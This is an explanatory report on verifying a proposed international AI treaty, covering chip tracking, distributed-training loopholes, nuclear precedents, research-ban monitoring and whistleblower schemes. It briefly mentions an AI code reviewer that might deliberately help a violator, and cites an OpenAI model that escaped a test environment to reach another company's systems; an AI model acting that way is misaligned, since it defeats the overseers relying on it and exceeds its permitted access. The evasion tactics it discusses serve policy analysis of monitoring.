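Customs records might show a country importing more servers or cooling equipment than its declared data centres need. Banks could look for similar mismatches. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a 2026 forum post, proposes a monitoring system modelled on checks against money laundering. It mentions programmers who built a tool for searching Ukraine's public procurement website, hoping to estimate the country's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and asking the suppliers of specialised data centre parts about their customers. These checks would work best against companies, because a defence ministry with a secret budget can pay for a data centre without showing its accounts to a foreign bank.

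Intercepted messages and human sources can reveal what a building is for, which a photograph usually can't. Baker and colleagues favour leaving this work to national agencies, because those agencies have decades of experience and few governments would let an international body spy on them. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing the source, and other governments then have to take the accusation on trust.

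Intelligence agencies can also be wrong. In 1998, American agencies suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, but American inspectors who went there in May 1999 found empty tunnels.

The number of chips that inspectors can't trace limits how big a hidden cluster can be, though it doesn't show where the cluster is. If a million chips are untraced, a secret project can have at most a million, and it would probably have far fewer.

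Combining these methods helps if their failures are independent. Suppose satellites would miss a certain site 30 per cent of the time, electricity records 50 per cent and financial checks 60 per cent. All three together would then miss it only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6). But a state that works to hide one kind of evidence will probably work to hide the others, so the real figure would be higher.

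### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for data centres, for three reasons. First, a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Second, chips are closer to what the treaty regulates. More than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to uses other than AI, and some data centres house secret government networks, so no state wants foreigners to visit them. Third, there are far fewer places to watch, because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips.

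Intelligence agencies would still monitor the construction of data centres, and the chips already in circulation give them good reason to. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if states tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden clusters only when the treaty started. A state planning to cheat would therefore do best to stockpile chips before signing, so intelligence agencies would have to start looking before then too.

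### The distributed-training gap

A search for large buildings is of little use if a developer can spread training across smaller ones. In distributed training, separate groups of chips work on different parts of the data and exchange updates over slower connections than those inside a data centre. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart considered a run divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. They thought a state would readily accept a 30 per cent higher cost to break a treaty this way.

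Under the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit, chips in different places count as one set if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second or work together on the same task. The draft sets this speed below that of AI networking equipment but above that of almost any home internet connection.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) described a gap in this rule. The draft already banned distributed training, but inspectors might be unable to prove it was happening. Someone could own thousands of chips in sets that were each below the limit, and if inspectors found one set, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. A MIRI researcher reviewed the published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator to predict how well it would work at untested sizes, and the team then changed the definition.

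Under the new wording, owners must also register any set with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have more memory relative to their speed than an H100, so a set could stay within the old limit and still have room for a much larger model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model with 80 billion parameters. To train a bigger one, several sites would have to divide the model between them, which usually means sending more data over the slow connections.

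MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and require five times as many sites. The extra cost probably wouldn't stop a government, but the extra sites are a bigger obstacle because technicians would have to set up and maintain each one, and MIRI expects the total to be in the tens of thousands. If every site had a one in 1,000 chance of exposure, a network of 2,000 sites would escape detection about 14 per cent of the time, and a network of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts.

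That calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that inspectors recognise what they have found. A small set of chips is legal, so finding one would prove little without evidence connecting it to the rest. The estimates of cost and numbers also come from simulated training runs larger than any real experiment. The new limit makes this kind of cheating considerably harder, but MIRI's claim to have closed the loophole depends on whether inspectors can connect one set of chips to the rest.

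### Four hidden nuclear programmes

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades, and four cases show how outsiders discovered secret work.

| Programme or site | Work began | Discovery | Time hidden | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | about 1982 | 1991 | about nine years | A defector, and inspections after the Gulf War |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2000 | 2002 | about two years | An Iranian opposition group |
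| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | about six years | Israeli intelligence |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | 2009 | two to three years | American, British and French intelligence |

Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret programme at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit. Western agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but badly underestimated the programme. They learned its true size only after Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors almost everywhere.

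The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly revealed Natanz in August 2002. American intelligence had probably noticed the site already, so the two years in the table are how long it stayed hidden from the public. Western agencies had also watched Fordow for some time before President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France exposed it on 25 September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days earlier, apparently after learning that others knew about it.

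American analysts had seen a building in Syria in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was, because Syria had disguised its outline. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor, and bombed the building that September. Satellites may likewise find a large building full of AI chips fairly easily, but other governments would still need evidence from inside to show that its owner was using the chips for banned work.

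*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined these three countries and North Korea, all of which had undeclared nuclear sites, and found that tips from intelligence agencies had prompted the IAEA's investigations in three of the four. Without help from national intelligence agencies, an AI inspectorate would probably find very little that a determined state wanted to hide.

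This record leaves out any site that nobody has found, so it can't show how often states that cheat get caught. The table would look the same if states had built eight secret sites and outsiders had found only four. Its detection times probably also understate how long discovery takes, because the best-hidden sites are the most likely to be missing. Outsiders can suspect a programme without knowing its size. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, and although foreign governments had long suspected a programme, they learned the number only when President de Klerk announced it in 1993.

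The US National Academies avoided this bias in a 2005 study of nuclear weapons and materials by estimating the largest secret stockpile or production effort that could go undetected. Chip accounts allow the same approach for AI.

Even the shortest time in the table is long compared with the time it takes to build a data centre. The AI company xAI says that in 2024 it built its first Memphis site, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. A secret site would take longer to build, but finding it after two years could easily be too late.

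### MIRI's answer to the charge that states would cheat

A common objection to the MIRI draft is that China or another power would sign it and then start a secret project. MIRI's researchers answer that the methods would probably work if governments were willing to use them fully. They accept that governments aren't willing today, but argue that leaders who thought superintelligence was likely to kill everyone would accept very intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars on better ones. These leaders would also threaten any state that couldn't prove its compliance, first with sanctions and ultimately with the destruction of its AI infrastructure. A covert project would have to evade controls on research as well as on chips, and its hardware would gradually wear out.

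The researchers don't expect the search to find everything. One of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If a single project had all of them, and each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about ten months with 10,000 or six days with 500,000. The treaty might be fairly safe at the low end but would be in serious trouble at the high end, and nobody currently knows which is closer to the truth.

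MIRI is right that a secret project needs chips, power, money and skilled people all at once, and that a mistake with any of them could expose it. The argument about political will is weaker because it assumes that leaders on all sides fear superintelligence. A leader who orders a secret project presumably fears it less, or fears more that a rival will build it first, and fear of superintelligence could strengthen that second motive. Scher and colleagues themselves expect that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of someone else's covert project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build their own superintelligence.

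Threatening to attack any state that can't prove its innocence also makes false alarms much more dangerous, as the 2003 war in Iraq showed. The threat is also hardest to believe between the United States and China, where the treaty most depends on it, because neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Israel, by contrast, could bomb a Syrian reactor at fairly little risk to itself.

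## Monitoring limits on AI research

A state with a small hidden cluster can make up for its shortage of chips with better algorithms. For this reason, advocates who start by limiting compute usually come to favor limiting research too. Scher and colleagues call research bans controversial and normally a bad idea, but they propose one because AI would otherwise keep improving through any input the treaty didn't limit.

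If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller sets of chips, until home computers are enough to reach that capability. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. The compute needed can also drop suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Inspectors would have plenty of warning of a steady decline but might have none of a sudden drop. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that chip controls would hardly matter.

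### What a research ban would cover

The draft treaty would restrict research that materially advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This includes research into better ways to train general-purpose models and into training them across scattered sites. Research into improving AI chips and their manufacture would also be restricted, partly because more efficient chips are easier to hide.

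A new international office would divide this work into prohibited research and controlled research, which scientists could continue under monitoring. Scher uses "restricted research" for the prohibited part only. The draft would also ban funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says these rules would still apply to people abroad, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty would still risk arrest.

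Some projects would be easy to classify. A team trying to train a general-purpose chatbot with a tenth of the usual compute would break the ban. A hospital could still use a standard design to train a small network to spot tumours in X-rays, because the draft encourages research on specific applications.

A third project might divide the experts. Suppose a drug company wants to predict how patients with a rare disease will respond to a treatment. It has records for only 300 patients, so its scientists invent a way for a model to learn from far fewer examples. The method might work just as well on text. Scher and colleagues point out that current AI needs much more data than a human does, which suggests that large improvements are possible. An inspector and the company could reasonably disagree about whether the work was medical research or a step towards superintelligence.

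The transformer would also have been a disputed case. Its inventors tested it in 2017 mainly on translating English into German and French, which looks like a specific application. Safety research raises the same problem. The treaty is supposed to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, so their work has to continue. But safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made chatbots far more useful and commercially attractive.

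Researchers could ask the new office for a ruling, and the office could revise which research was banned as the field changed. But Scher concedes that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, so the office would often be guessing. A project approved one year might also become illegal the next.

### How many chips a new idea needs

If new methods usually took thousands of chips to develop, chip controls would stop most of the research and inspectors would not need to monitor the researchers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in its experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. Some papers gave too little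 information for one or both figures.

The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. A single H100 is more than ten times as fast as those eight chips combined and could repeat all the experiments in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could test without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

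About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, which Scher puts at around 10^21 FLOP, would also have allowed about half. Eight H100s can do that much computation in less than four days. The MIRI draft sets higher limits, letting people keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites and train with about 10^22 FLOP without permission. Its chip rules would have allowed much of this research, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

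Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the original papers. The total compute used was higher, because researchers also ran failed experiments and sometimes needed much larger tests later. But they had little reason to save compute, and under a cap they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

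A cap might have more effect in the future. Among innovations that needed a measurable amount of computing, the FLOP used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more, so this trend doesn't show that they needed it.

### Proving an idea at scale

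Scher, citing an interview with Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, reports that many ideas work in small experiments but do poorly in large ones. Researchers who want to advance frontier AI therefore need to run large experiments, which are easier to detect.

Small experiments can mislead researchers. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The rule gave too little weight to data, which later researchers attributed partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested. In 2022, a team at DeepMind published a better rule, known as Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge in larger runs, so a researcher limited to eight chips might never have noticed the mistake.

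Improvements can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several separately and multiplied the gains, so they expected the changes to improve on an older design 21.7-fold, but together the changes improved on it 7.9-fold.

Anson Ho and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They looked for signs that newer algorithms make models improve faster as developers add parameters or data, and found the effect negligible. But they relied on records of past models, and developers increased compute as algorithms improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues used a better method for separating them, controlled experiments, although their models were small.

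DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of how far better methods can replace chips. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), its developers used 2.8 million chip-hours to match or beat a version of Llama 3 that had taken 30.8 million hours on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but even if the figures are right, 2.8 million hours is equivalent to running 2,000 chips for about two months. A covert team could develop methods like DeepSeek's on a few chips, but it would need a much larger cluster to build a model like DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors are therefore more likely to catch a team using a new method to build such a model than developing the method.

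### How many people inspectors would have to watch

A few researchers are harder to hide than a few chips, because their colleagues know who they are. Scher and colleagues collected rough estimates of how many people might matter.

| Group | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget | Fewer than 150 | A 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI lab |
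| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 names credited on six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Company staff numbers |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI software sites and online courses |

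Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the total number of frontier researchers. Inspectors could keep in touch with a group that size. Ten interviewers who each saw two people a day could meet all 5,000 company researchers in a working year. They could not do the same for everyone who has taken a machine learning course, though one of those people might have the next important idea.

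Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls this figure speculative. Even if it is right, 1 to 10 per cent of 5,000 researchers is 50 to 500 people. If Luan's estimate is about right, a government that gathered the best of them in one place might have enough researchers.

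Some researchers might also move to countries outside the treaty. The MIRI team proposes paying former AI developers to take up safer work, which would make them more expensive for other governments to hire. Similarly, in 1994 the United States and other countries set up a centre in Moscow to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Scher published a list of 28 ways to check or strengthen compliance with research limits. Five, such as educating researchers about the rules, would prevent violations without collecting evidence of them.

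| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | Automated code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance review of research plans; review before publication; education; record-keeping; model evaluations; secure workplaces |
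| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; monitoring of model use; review of training data; detection of banned experiments; limits on which models the chips can run |
| Spread of technology (3) | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing their spread; protecting existing algorithms and data |

Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find covert projects. The agencies would find AI research harder to detect than nuclear weapons, because its only large physical evidence is chips and data centres, and it needs few of them. Some violators might reveal themselves by publishing their results, so inspectors should read the scientific literature, as the IAEA already does.

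Lie detection is a weaker option, since scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. If 10 of 5,000 researchers were violators, a test that caught 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of innocent people would flag eight violators and 499 innocent people. Scher would use such results only as a reason to look further, but even that could ruin careers.

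The measures for declared organisations mostly extend ordinary company practice. Many employers already install monitoring software, and American chief executives have to certify their companies' financial reports. Scher would similarly have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that their organisation was doing no banned research. This would be cheap, but a determined government could find five people willing to lie.

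The measures against the spread of technology would include limits on new models, such as a 5 per cent cap on computer code in their training data to make them worse at AI research. Companies would also protect their unpublished methods and the weights of existing models. Scher doubts that corporate security could keep out a well-resourced state.

#### Automated code review

An AI system would read all the code at a high-risk organisation, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. It would report only signs of banned research, such as a new training algorithm. Scher ranks this first among the measures for declared organisations. Scher and Thiergart describe similar automated inspectors.

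Automated code review should catch accidental violations and employees who pursue a banned idea on company systems. It could also spot connections between projects that no single human reviewer would read. But it can examine only the code it receives. A dishonest company could keep a second set of code elsewhere, so inspectors would have to confirm that every relevant file had gone through the review. In the worst case, the reviewing system might deliberately help the violator.

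Whoever controls the reviewing system could change a few of its instructions to make it report trade secrets. The organisation under review would therefore want to inspect the system before letting it in, but the inspection would also help a cheating organisation learn how to deceive it.

#### Resident auditors

Auditors would work full time inside selected organisations. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would supply the auditors, who would work mainly in former AI companies and in projects that closely resemble banned research.

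An auditor can notice things that never appear in code, such as several senior researchers no longer attending meetings, or a team with a large budget and no obvious product. Auditors can also ask questions and compare the answers with the organisation's records. They are less likely to notice a few people working at home, and a researcher can develop an idea for months without writing anything down.

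The auditors would need enough expertise to recognise an important new method, so many would probably come from the small group of researchers they would monitor. They could pass secrets to their own governments or later employers. They could also harass researchers or threaten to report harmless work. Scher suggests a less intrusive alternative, in which organisations keep detailed records and hand over selected ones on request, but this would provide weaker evidence.

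#### Monitoring what people ask models to do

AI companies already scan for forbidden uses of their models, and would extend these scans to cover restricted research in users' questions, the model's answers and the tools it used. This would catch people who used a commercial model to design training methods, and groups of AI agents doing such work in a declared data centre.

Monitoring software would miss restricted AI research done on hidden chips, and running a model takes relatively few chips. Users could also disguise a project by dividing it into harmless-looking programming tasks. Software strict enough to catch these tasks would also flag many innocent programmers. At a service that handled a billion messages a day, wrongly flagging one message in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms daily.

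This is probably the easiest of Scher's measures to abuse, because it involves scanning ordinary people's private conversations. A government that can search them for AI research can also search them for political dissent by changing the list of forbidden subjects. Automated scanning reduces the number of officials who read the messages, but it also makes searching everyone's messages practical.

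#### Reviewing training runs for new methods

Inspectors would check that the code for training runs on monitored chips used only methods that were already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Scher considers this check especially valuable because a covert team with a better algorithm would want a large cluster to exploit it. If the team tried to use a declared cluster, the unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

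The review can't stop a state that has a big enough secret data centre. It might also miss a new method disguised as an old one, or an improvement in the training data. Many small experiments would escape review because they fall below the MIRI draft's threshold for approval.

Reviewers would see valuable training methods and might steal them. They could also use their power to hold back a rival's legitimate work. For example, the drug company with 300 patient records would have to show that its new method was irrelevant to frontier AI, and a reviewer from a competing country would have a strong incentive to ask for more evidence.

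### When AI does the research

Limits on AI research become harder to monitor as AI does more of the research. As long as human experts are essential, a covert project has to recruit from a fairly small group, and any recruit might talk. Scher argues that once AI can do the work, a project needs only compute. Interviews and sting operations would then be much less useful, because there would be hardly anyone to question or trap.

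An AI that does research is also easy to copy. A state that trained or stole one capable model could run as many copies as its chips allowed, and smaller models might run on consumer hardware. Inspectors would have fewer people to watch but would have to control model weights and many more computers.

Automating AI research would make it easier to monitor in one respect. AI systems don't currently have people's rights to privacy and free expression, so inspectors could record everything an automated researcher did without the same legal objections. They could also restrict chips to running approved models, but this would require confidence that those models couldn't do banned research, which current tests can't provide. The nearest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record, as Scher notes.

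A shortage of chips might still limit automated research. If better algorithms stop helping without more training compute, as in the extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, chip controls would continue to slow even a project with unlimited AI researchers. But Scher says it is not publicly known how far compute limits frontier research.

Scher and colleagues therefore want a treaty to take effect before AI can automate much of the research. That may already be difficult, since METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. However, Epoch AI's experiment suggests that models still can't do all of the research alone.

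### Nuclear secrets and encryption

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A similar law for AI could cover a training method invented at a university or in a private home.

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&amp;D*, recount that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Withholding the paper may therefore have slowed the German programme considerably.

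In 1979 the US government invoked the born-secret rule to stop The Progressive, an American magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Even readers of that article would have needed uranium or plutonium and an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb. Nuclear secrecy worked alongside strict control of materials, so its success doesn't show that secrecy is enough on its own. AI research leaks more easily, and someone who learns a new method can try it on a few chips. Mark and Scher also point to Jack Teixeira, an American airman whose leaked military documents circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. A government that can't keep its own classified files off the internet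 will find it even harder to contain ideas from thousands of private researchers.

Encryption is a closer parallel, because its methods are also code that people can copy and develop on ordinary computers. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption as a military item and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle for an academic project, sued for the right to publish it. A district court agreed with him that the code was a form of speech. On appeal, judges distinguished code that people read from code meant only for machines, and the case never reached the Supreme Court.

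American export controls on encryption also failed in practice. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which people could send abroad even though exporting the software required a licence. An AI treaty would have the advantage of binding many countries, whereas foreign programmers had no duty to obey American export rules. But it would still have to limit the spread of knowledge that companies and universities around the world already share.

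### Free speech, academic freedom and surveillance

In the United States, the main legal objection is that a research ban would restrict speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which courts presume is unconstitutional. To justify such an order on national security grounds, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The hydrogen bomb's effects were already known when the government tried to stop an article about it, but a case about superintelligence would have to rely on predictions.

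A government could argue that it was regulating conduct rather than speech. American courts have often upheld rules on what software does, and Mark and Scher think model weights probably don't count as protected speech. A ban on running certain experiments would therefore have a better chance in court than a ban on describing them. But the MIRI draft treaty also forbids teaching and publishing restricted research. Dropping those clauses would make the treaty easier to defend in an American court, but it would also let new methods spread more freely.

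Congress would have to act because no existing agency has clear authority to classify AI research. The federal regulator that Sanders and Casar want to create would need explicit authority to do so.

Academic researchers would have an especially strong claim to protection, since the courts have long defended academic freedom. But if a government exempted universities and regulated only companies, it would leave a large gap. Barnett's results show that many important methods took no more hardware than a university department could afford. Supporters of a ban reply that scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their own work. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. That precedent is encouraging, but those scientists helped write the rules and could change them as they learned more. An AI researcher would have much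 less say in a treaty run by the United States and China, and could face prison under it.

The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. The draft would have officials monitor the employment of researchers who had broken no law. Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing to build superintelligence carries a much greater risk of tyranny, because between one and ten people might control it. They suggest narrow powers, international oversight and public reporting to prevent abuse. Their reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting immediate surveillance to prevent a distant and uncertain danger. The safeguards would also be weakest in countries without independent courts, where researchers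 would need them most.

Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research. Automated checks could make it difficult for a declared company to continue banned work. The hardest problem is a secret data centre, where a state could test new methods and run AI researchers without any inspector seeing the code. Scher would rely mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find one.

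## Using whistleblowers and public reporting to find violations

Societal verification relies on citizens, employees and scientists to report violations by their own country. A government can hide a small data centre from satellites and keep its code from inspectors, but the people who work on the project will still know about it. In most arms control, their reports would supplement physical inspection. AI research leaves few physical traces, so for it these reports could be the main source of evidence.

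### From Szilard to Rotblat

The physicist Leo Szilard proposed the idea in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. Over the next 15 years, other writers worked out many of the details that now appear in AI treaty drafts. Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) collects their proposals. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised UN Charter that would require anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a UN inspection service. No nation could punish informants, and the UN would arrange rewards for them and asylum for them and their families.

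Lewis Bohn, who had written on the subject at RAND, wanted each government to make it a crime to keep a violation secret, and to publicise that law. Under his proposal, failing to publicise it would be a major breach of the treaty. In 1961 Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of $1 million (about $11 million today) for reporting a violation. The accused government would pay the reward and get the money back if the information proved wrong.

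Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, revived these ideas after the Cold War and introduced the term "societal verification". He argued that inspections 90 to 95 per cent effective are good enough for ordinary weapons. But in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few could blackmail everyone else. Rotblat doubted that technology alone could make inspections reliable enough for such a world. Advocates of a superintelligence ban would be just as unwilling to accept even one hidden violation.

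Rotblat wanted the treaty to make reporting violations both a legal right and a civic duty in every member state. His rule would make it lawful to tell a foreign body about a secret military project, which is normally treason.

Rotblat's evidence that people would come forward was a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. In each country, at least half of respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Across the whole survey, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 per cent of the sample, and people who tell a pollster they would report may not do so if they could go to prison for it. Campaigners also proposed a "Rotblat clause" on citizen reporting for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but the governments negotiating the treaty did not agree to it.

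Some later writers were enthusiastic about reports from the general public. Bansak (2012) describes a possible phone app that would let whole populations listen for nuclear tests. A US State Department speech, *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argued that the information revolution had brought Rotblat's concept closer to reality. But AI research causes no tremors for phones to detect, and neighbours who noticed the constant noise of cooling fans couldn't tell inspectors what the chips were doing. The Princeton workshop's organisers also warn that civilian analysts are mostly American or West European and tend to study countries their own governments already distrust, which China could fairly complain about.

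Rotblat also wanted scientists to keep a register of their colleagues' jobs and publications, and to ask questions when someone went quiet. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used this kind of clue in 1942, when he noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI, because companies already keep their best methods secret, but if 20 well-known researchers all left their jobs in the same month, it would still be worth asking why.

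### Designing a reporting scheme

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, so a treaty could use them while better technology was still in development. They say the reporting channels must withstand intense state surveillance. An encrypted website isn't enough if the security service can see who visits it. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. These meetings wouldn't draw suspicion to a whistleblower if inspectors met every employee.

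Baker and colleagues would also let employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told the inspectors. A technician who knows that a building holds 8,000 chips can report a false declaration only if they also know that the company declared 5,000. Employees could also confirm honest declarations, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as the purpose of whistleblower protections.

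The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report actual or planned violations, along with any relatives this puts at risk. It would forbid dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, imprisonment and other reprisals, and would make mistreating a whistleblower a violation of the treaty. It would also void any secrecy contract that would stop someone from reporting.

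The draft's rules on anonymity seem to conflict. The treaty's technical body must keep informants' identities secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If the sharing rule took precedence, China could learn the identity of a Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese project. The drafters could fix this by exempting informants' identities from what the body shares.

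Immunity from prosecution matters because the people with the best evidence have often taken part in the violation. Clause 24 of ControlAI's British draft bill would make retaliation a crime and give the Home Secretary six months to set up an anonymous channel for reporting to a law enforcement authority. It would grant immunity to people who reported in good faith and had taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The second condition might exclude a junior engineer who had followed orders for a year before speaking up. However, another clause would reduce the liability of anyone who materially helped to expose someone else's offence before coming under investigation.

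A more basic problem is that the immunity applies to prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the bill, but the offence of developing superintelligence is in Part 2. A court might read the immunity as covering that offence too, but an engineer deciding whether to contact the police would want more certainty. Reports would also go only to British authorities, which would be little help to someone reporting a secret project run by the British government.

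The British clause doesn't mention rewards. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Since 2010 the SEC has offered whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and it has paid out more than $2 billion. Under the British bill, a company could face a fine of 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be £1 billion for a company with a turnover of £10 billion. On the SEC's terms, the informant would receive £100 million to £300 million of that. But a treaty body can't easily fine a defence ministry, so rewards for exposing state projects would need a separate fund.

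Rotblat was wary of financial rewards for whistleblowers because they might encourage false reports, and thought people should report violations out of moral obligation. But a researcher who reports a violation may never work in the field again, so a scheme without compensation would depend on people willing to accept that loss.

Asylum is probably worth more than money to someone exposing a state project. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers asylum or humanitarian protection, safe-conduct documents and secure transit, and extends the protection to their families. Otherwise, a government could keep its scientists quiet by threatening their children.

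Leaders can also encourage staff to report violations. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter, and the replies filled about 700 pages. Scher proposes similar public orders to report secret AI projects. These would give junior staff some protection, but a leader who had personally approved such a project could issue the order and still punish anyone who obeyed it.

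### Whistleblower law in late 2026

American law protects AI employees who report problems only in some cases. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal rules for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

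The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. Both were still proposals in August.

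California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold for protection. It protects warnings about catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. The final text covers those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data centre technician who noticed a room of unregistered chips would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

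Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office also runs an anonymous online channel for reports. But the act doesn't prohibit superintelligence, so building it would not in itself be a breach.

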